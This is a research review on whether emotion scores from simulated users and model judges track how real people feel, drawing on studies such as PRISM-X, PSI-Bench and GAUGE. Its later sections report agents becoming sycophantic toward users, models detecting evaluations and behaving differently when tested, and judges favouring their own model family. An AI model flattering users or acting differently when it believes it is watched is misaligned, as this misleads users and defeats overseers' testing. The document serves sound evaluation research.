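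The annotators were also helped by seeing the model's input, which includes the character's hidden intention and the rules for which replies will raise or lower the score. If the background says that the woman wants someone to listen and that advice will irritate her, anyone who has read it will answer "down" when the agent lists four tips for falling asleep. Agreement here shows that people and the model apply the same rules in the same way, but a real woman with the same quarrel might have been glad of the tips.

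No one checked the size of the changes either, so the model could get every direction right and still rank the agents wrongly. A gain of 2 points and a gain of 6 both count as "up", but from a start of 40, eight gains of 2 produce a final score of 56 and eight gains of 6 produce 88.

The second question is easier to pass than the first because the annotators had already seen the answer and an explanation. Several different changes may seem reasonable for the same reply.

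The study supports the limited claim that observers usually find the direction of SAGE's changes plausible. A simulation that failed this test wouldn't be worth using. But because the characters are invented, the annotators could judge only plausibility. The study doesn't show whether real people in the characters' position would feel better or worse, which someone would have to ask them to find out.

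### How well observers recover what people feel

If observers could reliably tell what people feel from their writing, checking a score against observers' ratings would be nearly as good as checking it against the writers' own ratings. Several research teams have collected both kinds of ratings and compared them.

In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, language models matched the authors' own labels better than human annotators did because they found more of the emotions the authors had reported. Averaged across emotions, the models found 50%, compared with 29% for annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author and 24% for annotators from other groups. But when a model named an emotion, it was right only 38% of the time, no more often than the annotators who resembled the author.

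The models also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so their agreement was a poor guide to how often they matched the author. For sadness and grief, which matter a good deal in emotional support, annotators who resembled the author did at least as well as the models.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) describes a similar test. Researchers hid the word each Reddit user had used for their own emotion and asked language models to supply it. The models' answers matched the writers' words poorly. Giving the models a few examples showed promise, so some of the gap may be fixable.

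In a conversation, unlike a post, a listener can ask questions and watch the reaction. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) studied written customer-service conversations. The 179 participants thought they were talking to a chatbot, but a human operator wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards, participants labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

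The annotators agreed with each other reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21, so annotators can agree about a message and still be wrong about the person who wrote it.

The results for gratitude show this best. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it, with a kappa of 0.96, probably because they looked for words like "thank you". But of the cases where the annotator or the participant labelled a message as grateful, both did so in only 28%, and only the annotator did in 56%. Relief, by contrast, was reported only by the participant in over 70% of cases, and annotators often labelled it as gratitude instead. If the woman with the quarrel writes "thanks, that helps", observers will probably all agree that she is grateful, but they may well be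 wrong about that and miss that she is relieved.

These participants were acting out scenarios, so their emotions may have been mild. Some may not have thought a routine thank-you worth labelling as an emotion, and better instructions might have raised the agreement.

Speech should give observers more evidence, since they can hear the voice. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels of podcast speech and tested them on other recordings. One test set, MuSE, contains 273 monologues, and speakers rated their own pleasure and arousal right after each one. The table gives the models' agreement on MuSE as a concordance correlation, which is like a Pearson correlation but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in level or spread.

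| Model's input and what it predicts | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Audio, pleasure | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Transcript (ModernBERT), pleasure | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The audio model predicted fairly well how worked up speakers sounded to observers (their arousal), but its predictions were almost unrelated to how worked up the speakers said they were. Agreement on pleasure also fell, though less. Part of the drop may come from the design, because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. But the drop remained when the models' predictions were averaged over a monologue. The observers did no better than the models. Agreement between their ratings, averaged over each monologue, and the speakers' own ratings was 0.35 for pleasure and −0.18 for arousal.

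The most encouraging result for simulated users comes from the same study. El-Tawil and colleagues had an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each recording was to the speaker. The model's predictions of pleasure agreed with the speakers' ratings at 0.8 on the most significant MuSE monologues, 0.49 at the next level down, and near zero on the least significant. People who turn to a chatbot in distress usually talk about something that matters to them, so their words may reveal more about how they feel than a typical social media post does.

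The same model, gpt-oss-20B, both rated the significance and made the predictions, so it may have picked out the monologues in which the emotion was easiest to read. Two other models trained on transcripts did not do significantly worse on the top group, which suggests that the result is not specific to gpt-oss-20B, although gpt-oss-20B still chose the group. A stronger test would have the speakers rate the significance themselves.

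Poor agreement on single messages would not necessarily ruin a comparison of agents. If observers' errors were random, they would mostly cancel over a few hundred conversations, and the averages could still rank the agents correctly. But observers' errors about gratitude don't look random. An agent that closes every conversation with a polite summary will get more thank-yous, and observers will credit it each time, whether or not its users feel better.

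### When the person seeking support gives the rating

The studies closest to the purpose of an emotion score involve real requests for support. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) introduced ESConv, a collection of conversations in which one person supports another. The person seeking support rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, which gives a direct measure of whether they felt better.

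*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used a Claude model to rate 65 of these conversations on eight dimensions. The model's average rating correlated most strongly with the supporters' own view of how relevant their replies were, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.30 with the seekers' view of that relevance and 0.17 with their view of the supporter's empathy. There was almost no correlation (0.06) with the fall in the seekers' emotional intensity.

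With 65 conversations, a correlation of 0.06 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible. A high correlation is also harder to find in these data because the five-point scale is coarse and ESConv's quality criteria favoured conversations in which the seeker improved by at least one point, which leaves less variation to explain. A correlation anywhere near 0.8 would still have shown up.

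A predictor built on seekers' own ratings did better. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes one based on GPT-4o-mini, which predicted the intensity of ESConv seekers' negative emotions after the conversation. Its predictions correlated with the seekers' ratings at 0.345, accounting for about 12% of the variation. This is consistent with the 0.06, which concerns how much the conversation helped. What seekers write partly shows how upset they are at the end, but how much the conversation helped also depends on how upset they were before it began.

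The same researchers then used the predictor to score agents that had talked to simulated users. A model trained on counselling data scored best. It wrote 73 words per turn, while most of the others wrote 20 to 25. The researchers advise caution about this result because ESConv contains few conversations like that. They also suspect such long replies might overwhelm a real person. So a predictor that works moderately well on conversations between people may fail on an agent with an unusual style, and developers keep producing agents with new styles.

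### A chatbot study in which both measures improved

Some evidence is more favourable. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large technology company discussed a stressful work situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Cognitive reappraisal means looking at a situation differently so that it becomes less upsetting. Participants rated their stress about the situation on a five-point scale before and after the session, which averaged 23 minutes. The mean rating fell from 3.38 to 3.09.

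The researchers also divided each conversation into thirds and rated the participants' text with a sentiment classifier, a stress classifier and a language model that scored stress from 1 to 5. All three measures showed less negativity or stress in the last third than in the first, which matched participants' reports of feeling less stressed. The stress classifier's scores did not change significantly between the first and middle thirds.

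This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chatbot asked its questions in a fixed order. Early on, it asked participants what the situation was and which part of it troubled them most. Near the end, it asked how they could see the problem as a challenge and what new perspectives might turn it into an opportunity. Anyone who answered cooperatively would have written more cheerful text towards the end, even if they were as stressed as before. The study also had no control group, so some of the fall in reported stress might have come from taking a break or from writing about the problem.

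Many participants' stress ratings did not change. The researchers' statistical test normally leaves out people whose rating stayed the same, and the reported results fit a sample of about 43. That would mean about 57 of the 100 participants gave the same stress rating before and after. One participant said their stress hadn't changed but the session had helped them structure their approach to the situation. A text-based rating could easily have counted that conversation as a success.

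Bhattacharjee and colleagues report averages for both measures but no correlation between them across participants, and the averages don't show whether the people whose text improved most were also the people who felt better. Suppose four people's own stress ratings fall by 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, and the ratings of their text fall by 0, 0, 1 and 2 points, respectively. Both measures fall by 0.75 on average, but the correlation between them is −0.82.

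Averages might be enough for a developer who only wants to rank agents, but the study tested a single chatbot, so it can't show whether text-based ratings would rank several chatbots in the same order as people would. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the text-based ratings only as supporting evidence. They have a transcript and two stress ratings for each of their 100 participants, so they could calculate the missing correlation without recruiting anyone else.

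## How simulated users differ from the people they stand for

A simulated user replaces a person both in talking to the agent and in reporting how the conversation felt. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated versions of themselves on both tasks. It recorded which agent each person preferred rather than anyone's mood. But it matched every person with a simulated version that talked to the same agents, which none of the validation studies of SAGE, EIBench or EMPA did.

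### One person and one simulated twin

The 530 participants came from 52 countries and had all rated chatbot answers for the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. This time, each talked to four agents side by side without knowing which was which. All four ran on Meta's open-weight Llama models. The first was the standard release, and the second had extra training on the pooled PRISM ratings. The third had that training plus settings learned for each participant, and the fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

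Participants did this four times, each on a different topic: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their own emotional wellbeing. After at least two minutes of conversation, they ranked the four agents and rated each from 0 to 100. The two agents with extra training scored 4 to 6 points higher than the standard release, and the prompted agent scored nearly 4 points lower.

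Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the real person's four conversations and ranked the agents. In the other, GPT-4o got only the topic, held its own conversations with all four agents and then ranked them. This second version is closer to how SAGE works.

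Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Four agents make six pairs. To calculate tau, subtract the number of pairs that are in opposite orders in the two rankings from the number that are in the same order in both, then divide the result by six. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Source of the ranking | Average tau with the person's own ranking | Picked the person's favourite |
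|---|---|---|
| The same person's 0–100 ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

People's ratings didn't always match the rankings they gave a moment later, so 0.57 is a more sensible target than 1. A tau of 0.11 is far below that. It means the twins put about 56% of pairs in the same order as the person, compared with 50% by chance.

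Yet the twins predicted the agents' overall performance very well. When the researchers combined all the rankings into one strength estimate per agent, the estimates from the twins that held conversations correlated with those from people at 0.98 and put the four agents in the same order. The twins that only read transcripts reached 0.99 but swapped the top two agents, which were nearly tied in the estimates from people.

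These correlations are based on four agents. If these are treated as a sample of all the agents a developer might compare, the 95% confidence interval around 0.98 runs from about 0.33 to nearly 1. Random guessing would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four agents correctly. The result is encouraging, but a test with twenty agents would be much more convincing.

### Right on average and wrong about individuals

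The twins could get the totals right with little information about each person. Suppose, for example, that 100 people compare two agents, A and B, and so do their 100 twins.

| | Twin prefers A | Twin prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Person prefers B | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty of the 100 people and 60 of their twins prefer A, so the averages match exactly. But only 56 twins agree with the person they simulate, which gives a tau of (56 − 44) / 100 = 0.12. Guessing "A" for everyone would predict 60 people's preferences correctly, four more than the twins do.

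In PRISM-X, part of the individual error came from the order of the agents in GPT-4o's prompt. The conversing twins ranked the first agent best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. People slightly favoured the last position, at 28.6%. The bias distorted individual rankings but mostly cancelled out in the totals, because the researchers had randomised the order and each agent came first about equally often. If the same agent had always come first, the totals would probably have been wrong as well.

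SAGE scores one conversation at a time, so this bias can't affect it, but a bias toward one agent's style would not cancel out in the same way.

The totals also matched because people and twins largely liked the same things. Both were more likely to rank an agent best if its replies were longer, more specific and more sycophantic, and to about the same degree. The one exception was that only people rewarded agents that tried to build a relationship with them. So simulated users can reproduce people's short-term preferences, including a liking for flattery that may not be good for them.

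Accuracy about the average may be enough for a developer choosing between two agents, but it isn't enough for finding out whom an agent harms. An agent might comfort 95 people out of 100 and make the other five feel much worse, and simulated users as inaccurate as these would do little to show which five. Kirk and colleagues found that the conversing twins predicted people somewhat better on emotional wellbeing and values than on free topics, but they don't suggest that this makes the twins good substitutes for people on those subjects.

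### How the simulated users talked

A language model rated every message from people and twins on several traits, from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Conversing twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the agent | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the agent as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

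Real users hardly ever flattered the agent, and 90% got the lowest score for sycophancy. They also wrote short, informal fragments with mistakes, while the twins wrote polished paragraphs. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister were real, she might open with "cant sleep, sister stuff". A twin would probably explain the dinner, the history and her feelings about both, and thank the agent for its insight. That makes the agent's work easier, because it doesn't have to find out what is wrong. SAGE's rule that characters must not state their hidden intention should reduce this problem, though it doesn't stop them from being effusive.

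The twins' conversations were also more alike than people's on every topic. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the twins' stayed tightly clustered. On other topics, the twins drifted towards familiar debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or news from after GPT-4o's training.

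A developer who runs 100 simulated scenarios and calculates a margin of error from them assumes that they represent 100 different problems. If they are really variations on a dozen, the margin of error will be too small, and the test will miss any problems that the model never generates.

The same four agents also were more sycophantic (by 0.41 points out of 10), more specific (by 0.85) and more opinionated (by 1.25) with simulated users than with people. So even a perfectly accurate judge of the simulated conversations would be judging behaviour that real users wouldn't have seen.

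Kirk and colleagues also examined how each side's behaviour affected the other's. They predicted how sycophantic each message would be from how sycophantic the other party's previous message was, controlling for the writer's own earlier sycophancy.

| Effect of a one-point rise in sycophancy | People | Conversing twins |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent, on the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
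| By the user, on the agent's next message | +0.151 | −0.084 |

In human conversations, flattery from either side was followed by slightly more flattery from the other, while in simulated ones, the agent became less sycophantic after the user became more so. These effects are small, and they are statistical associations, not experimental results. But a gradual slide into mutual agreement is one of the problems developers of companion chatbots would most want to catch, and these simulated conversations were less likely to produce it.

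Attempts at closeness followed a similar pattern. People became friendlier when the agent did, whereas the twins were friendly throughout, whatever the agent wrote. An emotion score is supposed to measure how the user responds to the agent, so it is of little use when the user's manner is fixed.

GPT-4o was at least two years behind the best models of late 2026, and the prompts were simple. Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation method as widely used but relatively naive.

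### Depressed patients who recover by the third turn

For emotional support, the most important difference may be how fast simulated users get better. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) examined simulated depressed patients of the kind used to train counsellors. They combined seven language models with two ways of setting up a patient and compared the resulting conversations with human ones.

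A language model assigned each patient message to a stage of therapy, or marked it as filler if it had no therapeutic content. In the *problem* stage, patients go over the same trouble without much reflection. In *transition*, they begin to examine their thoughts and feelings, and in *change*, they come to see or feel things differently. Twenty mental health professionals labelled a sample of the messages, and the model's label matched the majority label 80% of the time.

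The simulated patients had mostly left the problem stage by about turn 3, while over 40% of the human patients' messages were still in that stage at every turn through turn 16, the last one compared. The simulated patients' mood was almost uniformly negative at first and was becoming positive by turn 4, while 30% to 50% of the human patients were neutral at any given turn. The human patients wrote about 18 words per message, compared with 64 to 319 for the simulated patients, depending on the setup.

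Because privacy rules make recordings of therapy hard to obtain, Hoang and colleagues used human conversations produced by actors and crowd workers. An actor playing a depressed patient might stay depressed to remain in role, which would exaggerate how quickly simulated patients improve by comparison. Crowd workers might hurry to a happy ending, which would have the opposite effect.

The two groups also had different conversation partners. The simulated patients talked to a language model, so some of their quick progress may come from how that model conducts a session. Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern with a second counsellor model, but they did not test the simulated patients with a human counsellor.

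The professionals' comments support the finding without relying on the human conversations. They found the less realistic simulated patients too polished and self-reflective, and too quick to propose coping strategies, whereas real patients often feel overwhelmed at first and struggle to say what is wrong. When they compared pairs of simulated conversations, they usually preferred the one whose simulator ranked higher on PSI-Bench. But the simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, so this doesn't show that the benchmark can distinguish between simulators ranked closer together.

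### How early recovery inflates a score

Hoang and colleagues did not compute an emotion score, but SAGE's rules can be used to show how early recovery would affect one. Suppose the simulated woman's score rises by 4 points per reply just because the model tends to bring conversations like this to a good end. The change that the agent's reply deserves is added to those 4 points. Four agents each start with a score of 40 and write up to eight replies.

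| Agent | Deserved change per reply | Final score without the drift | Final score with the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 32 | 64 |
| B | +1 | 48 | 80 |
| C | +4 | 72 | 100 |
| D | +6 | 88 | 100 |

Agent A makes the woman feel worse but appears to help her a good deal. Agents C and D should score 16 points apart, but they tie because the scale stops at 100. D's conversation also ends after six replies, so any later mistakes would go unseen.

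Agents A and B keep their order because the drift is the same for both. In practice, the drift might differ between them, because simulated users with higher scores are easier to talk to. An agent whose users' scores drift upward early could then increase its lead.

About half of SAGE's characters left their conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so recovery isn't automatic. The drift toward recovery may therefore be small, but it could still differ depending on which model plays the user.

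Developers can check whether a simulated user's score rises regardless of what the agent says by pairing it with an agent that gives the same noncommittal answer every time, such as "I see". If the score still rises, the developer knows how much of the rise comes from the simulation. Real people might also feel slightly better after writing down their troubles, so the ideal comparison would have real people talk to the same unhelpful agent.

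### Real customers and simulated customers

Two studies replaced the simulated user with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Researchers can check whether the agent changed the right records, so these studies can directly compare its success rates with real and simulated users. However, the real people were still playing customers from written instructions.

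Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 requests to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, in up to 77.8% of cases.

The simulated customers made things easier for the agent. They gave all the relevant details at once, and they changed their approach without complaint in situations where people complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's turns, and 1% were short, compared with 29%.

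Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had held and rated, which is closer to what an emotion score does. The model rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the people did by 55% of the scale, and overall quality higher by 18%. It rated task success slightly lower than they did. A reader can check in the transcript whether the agent booked the flight, but has to guess how the conversation felt to the customer.

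In *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated users (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50% by design. The agent averaged 45.2% with American participants.

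Those averages are fairly close, but they hide large errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated users was 60%. The average size of the error across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how they were selected. A task that failed all five attempts may have done so partly through bad luck, and would then do better in another five attempts even with the same simulated user. Bad luck is less likely to explain the gap at 60%, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

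The simulation was also more accurate for some people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues compared White Americans who speak Standard American English with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

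The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but the simulation was about as inaccurate for young Indians as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. People probably vary at least as much in how they express distress as in how they return a purchase, so an emotion score may well be similarly inaccurate for some groups.

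Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People misunderstood or left something out more often than simulated users did. A test with simulated users will therefore reveal little about how an agent copes with a confused person.

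### Whether stronger models make better simulated users

Evidence is mixed on whether these problems disappear as models improve. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on overall similarity to people, based on how it talked, how often the agent succeeded with it and how it rated the conversations. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Greater general ability reliably went with greater similarity only among OpenAI's GPT models.

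In PSI-Bench, the smaller gpt-oss-20b resembled human patients more than gpt-oss-120b did, under both ways of setting up the simulated patient. The setup generally mattered more than the choice of model. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are too coherent and self-aware to play someone who is struggling.

Switching to a newer model for the simulated user can also change the results, and the change alone doesn't show whether they are more accurate. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, the same agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. An emotion score could rise in the same way, and a developer might credit the agent for the increase.

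Attempts to improve the prompt have also had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers, GPT-5-mini's similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviours became more human and others less so. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups the simulation had represented worst.

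Training a model to play users looks more promising, although the four such models that Zhou and colleagues tested all scored below the best general-purpose ones. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation based on the same user profile and had to pick out the human. When a small model trained for the purpose played the user, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. They recognised ordinary simulated users by their neat structure, overloaded messages and excessive cooperation. But a simulated user could write exactly like a person and still be comforted by things that would not comfort that person.

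### More varied help seekers

If simulated users are too easy to help, agents' scores should fall when the users become more difficult. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trained a small Llama model on 8,868 support conversations from Reddit and used it to play help seekers with different profiles. Each profile sets nine features, such as how much the person resists advice and discloses, how long their messages are and how they cope with problems.

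The simulator contains four small add-on networks, or *experts*, to keep the profile's influence from fading over a long conversation. The profile determines how much each expert contributes, and these proportions stay fixed throughout. After training, one expert specialised in open and cooperative people, and another in withdrawn people who disclose little.

Seven agents then talked to these help seekers and to those from earlier simulators. GPT-4o-mini rated the agents' replies from 1 to 5. With the earlier, cooperative help seekers, all the agents received similarly high scores for support skills. With the varied ones, scores dropped sharply and the ranking of the agents changed. The agents tended to apologise repeatedly when help seekers resisted advice, and kept asking questions when help seekers said little.

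A lower score might only mean that GPT-4o-mini rates agents lower when their conversation partner is grumpy. To check this, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations.

| Skill | Drop according to GPT-4o-mini | Drop according to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Comforting | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Making suggestions | 1.07 | 1.58 |
| Sharing experiences | 1.07 | 0.42 |
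| Giving information | 1.47 | 1.92 |

The students' ratings dropped more than the model's on four of the five skills, so the agents do seem to have provided worse support. The smallest of those four drops was in comforting, the skill closest to what an emotion score measures. The students' and the model's ratings of individual conversations also agreed least on comforting, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

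These results don't show that the harder help seekers rank agents correctly. Clinical psychology students judged these simulated help seekers more realistic than three earlier simulators in about 70% of comparisons. But the simulated help seekers follow their profiles only moderately well, especially on features such as resistance. People who post on Reddit may also differ from those who confide in a chatbot, and Heo and colleagues recommend choosing profiles that match an agent's intended users. Still, if the kind of help seeker can change the ranking, a developer who tests with only one kind may pick the wrong agent.

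### Whether agents can tell that the user is simulated

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This ability, called *evaluation awareness*, has become a concern in safety testing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given a random conversation of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each of the three developers' models, the newest did best.

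Many of those tests were short questions or coding tasks, which a model could recognise as tests even without a simulated user. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies audits that are more similar to an emotional support test. In these audits, one language model plays the user and simulates everything else around the agent for up to 30 turns. The researchers showed the agent's own model an audit and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic.

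| Model | Chose the ordinary audit as more realistic | Chose the improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

If the audits were indistinguishable from real use, the figures would be about 50%. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers had the simulating model draft several versions of each step, had the agent's own model criticize them, and kept the most realistic one. The percentages may still overstate the audits' realism. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon reports that models rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second, and that pairwise comparisons like these imply more realism than the same models' ratings of each transcript separately.

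The audits often involve unusual situations and invented software tools, so models may recognize them as tests from something other than the simulated user. *Do models know when they are being evaluated* offers some evidence that users can be a clue, listing an excessively formal user among the features that models sometimes detect. But none of these studies changes only whether the user is real while holding everything else constant, and none concerns emotional support. They also ask the model directly, which shows that it can tell a test from real use but not that it does so unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

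Realism does seem to affect the relevant behaviour. In the improved audits, the two Claude models more often gave in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with them once. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the change to the audits having become gentler and more gradual, which is a different explanation from the models failing to notice the test. Under either explanation, a developer who relied on the cruder audits would have underestimated how sycophantic these models are. PRISM-X also shows that an agent can behave differently in a test without recognising it, because it responds to how the user writes.

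### The comparison that is still missing

There appears to be no published study that compares simulated emotion scores with the mood reports of matched people. In such a study, people with real troubles would rate their mood before and after talking to an agent, and a simulated version of each person would talk to the same agent about the same trouble.

Some studies compare real and simulated users, but they measure what people express in writing rather than what they feel. *VicSim* (2025) uses a classifier to identify emotions in text from real and simulated people reporting safety incidents. It finds that both express more negative feeling early on and that the simulated people express more emotion overall. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares real and simulated users' criticism of an agent, using 4,000 held-out conversations.

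PRISM-X comes closest to comparing simulated users' moods with people's, because it matches simulated users to its participants and includes a conversation about emotional wellbeing. But participants talked to four agents at once, so a mood rating afterwards could not have shown which agent was responsible. A new study could give each person one agent per session and have them rate their mood on a slider before and after. With enough agents, the data would show whether simulated scores rank the agents in the same order as changes in people's moods, and could also be used to correct those scores.

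## What goes wrong when one model family plays several roles

If a developer runs SAGE with its default settings on a DeepSeek agent, DeepSeek models write the agent's replies, play the upset person and decide how that person feels. Any of the three pairs of roles can share a bias.

When the agent and judge come from the same model family, the judge may show self-preference and overrate the agent's replies. If the agent tells the woman who quarrelled with her sister that her feelings are "completely valid", the judge may score the sentence as warm because it might well have written the same one, where another reader would find it stale.

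The second coupling is between the simulated user and the judge. When both come from the same model family, one misreading of emotion can be counted twice. Suppose the family wrongly treats analyzing the causes of a quarrel as the best way to comfort someone afterward. The simulated user then responds to an analysis with "that really helps." The judge gives credit for both the thanks and the analysis, so one mistake produces two signs of success that appear to be separate. SAGE's validation had this weakness because one model produced all the ratings it compared.

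The third problem arises when the agent and the simulated user come from the same model family, because they may share an idea of what comforting talk sounds like. The agent would then produce phrases that cheer up this particular simulated user. A neutral judge would correctly report that the user cheered up, so changing the judge would not expose the problem. An agent trained on a simulated user's scores, as in the RLVER method, could match that user even more closely than an agent that only shares its model family.

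The evidence is most direct for the first coupling. For the other two, most of it comes from tests of something other than emotion, and part of the case has been argued but not yet tested.

### Estimating self-preference

High marks from a judge for its own family don't prove self-preference, because the family's agents may be good. Comparing the marks with another judge's isn't enough either, because the other judge may be stricter with everyone. A difference of differences deals with both problems:

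D = [J₁(own) − J₂(own)] − [J₁(rest) − J₂(rest)]

J₁ is the judge under suspicion, and J₂ is a judge from another family. "Own" is the average score of agents from J₁'s family, and "rest" is the average score of all other agents.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, applied this to 25 customer-service agents, six of them Claude models. A language model played the customers, and several judges rated the conversations from 1 to 7. Overall, ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about 0.8 points lower than those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gap was wider for the Claude agents, and D was +0.75. The averages below are invented to reproduce these two figures.

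| | Six Claude agents | 19 other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average from Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Average from GPT-5.5 | 3.63 | 2.88 |
| Difference | 1.37 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5's general strictness affects both columns, so subtracting 0.62 from 1.37 removes it and leaves a difference of +0.75. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave a similar result of +0.67.

The estimate, which Bodhwani and colleagues call scale-invariant, doesn't change if one judge is stricter by a fixed amount, but it does if one judge spreads its scores more widely. A judge that uses more of the scale will put every strong agent further above the weak ones, and most of the Claude agents were strong. Some of the 0.75 could come from this difference in spread.

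The two judges still ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The agents ranged from a small Llama model to some of the best models of early 2026, and a bonus of three-quarters of a point rarely changes the order of agents whose scores are far apart. The bonus matters more when a developer compares two good agents or requires a minimum score before release.

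GAUGE also shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of two similar agents. The benchmark can check whether an agent completed the customer's task. Opus 4.8 scored the less successful agent higher in under 1% of pairs whose success rates were at least 10 percentage points apart, but in 31% of closer pairs. Self-preference is only one possible cause of these errors, and some of the close pairs may have been too close for the task results to show reliably which agent was better.

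### Which judge is biased

D shows that two judges treat a family differently, but it can't show which is wrong. Opus 4.8 could be overrating Claude agents by 0.75 points, GPT-5.5 could be underrating them by 0.75, or each could account for part of the gap.

The task results in GAUGE offer an outside reference. The next table shows averages of the agents' published ranks, from 1 (best) to 25 (worst).

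| Agents | Average rank by task success | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three OpenAI agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 others | 17.1 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

Opus 4.8 ranked the Claude agents lower than they would rank by task success, and GPT-5.5 ranked them lower still. Both judges put the three OpenAI agents first. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the +0.75 to self-preference, but it may be due as much to GPT-5.5 underrating Claude as to Opus 4.8 favouring it. Task success isn't a perfect reference, because the judges also rated the quality of the service, and the OpenAI agents may have been more pleasant to deal with.

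Unlike a booking task, a comforting conversation leaves no record of whether it succeeded, so the outside reference has to come from people. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had human annotators compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages and had 12 models judge the same pairs. They calculated how much more often each judge preferred a related model's responses than the annotators did, then subtracted the average excess for six control judges from other model families.

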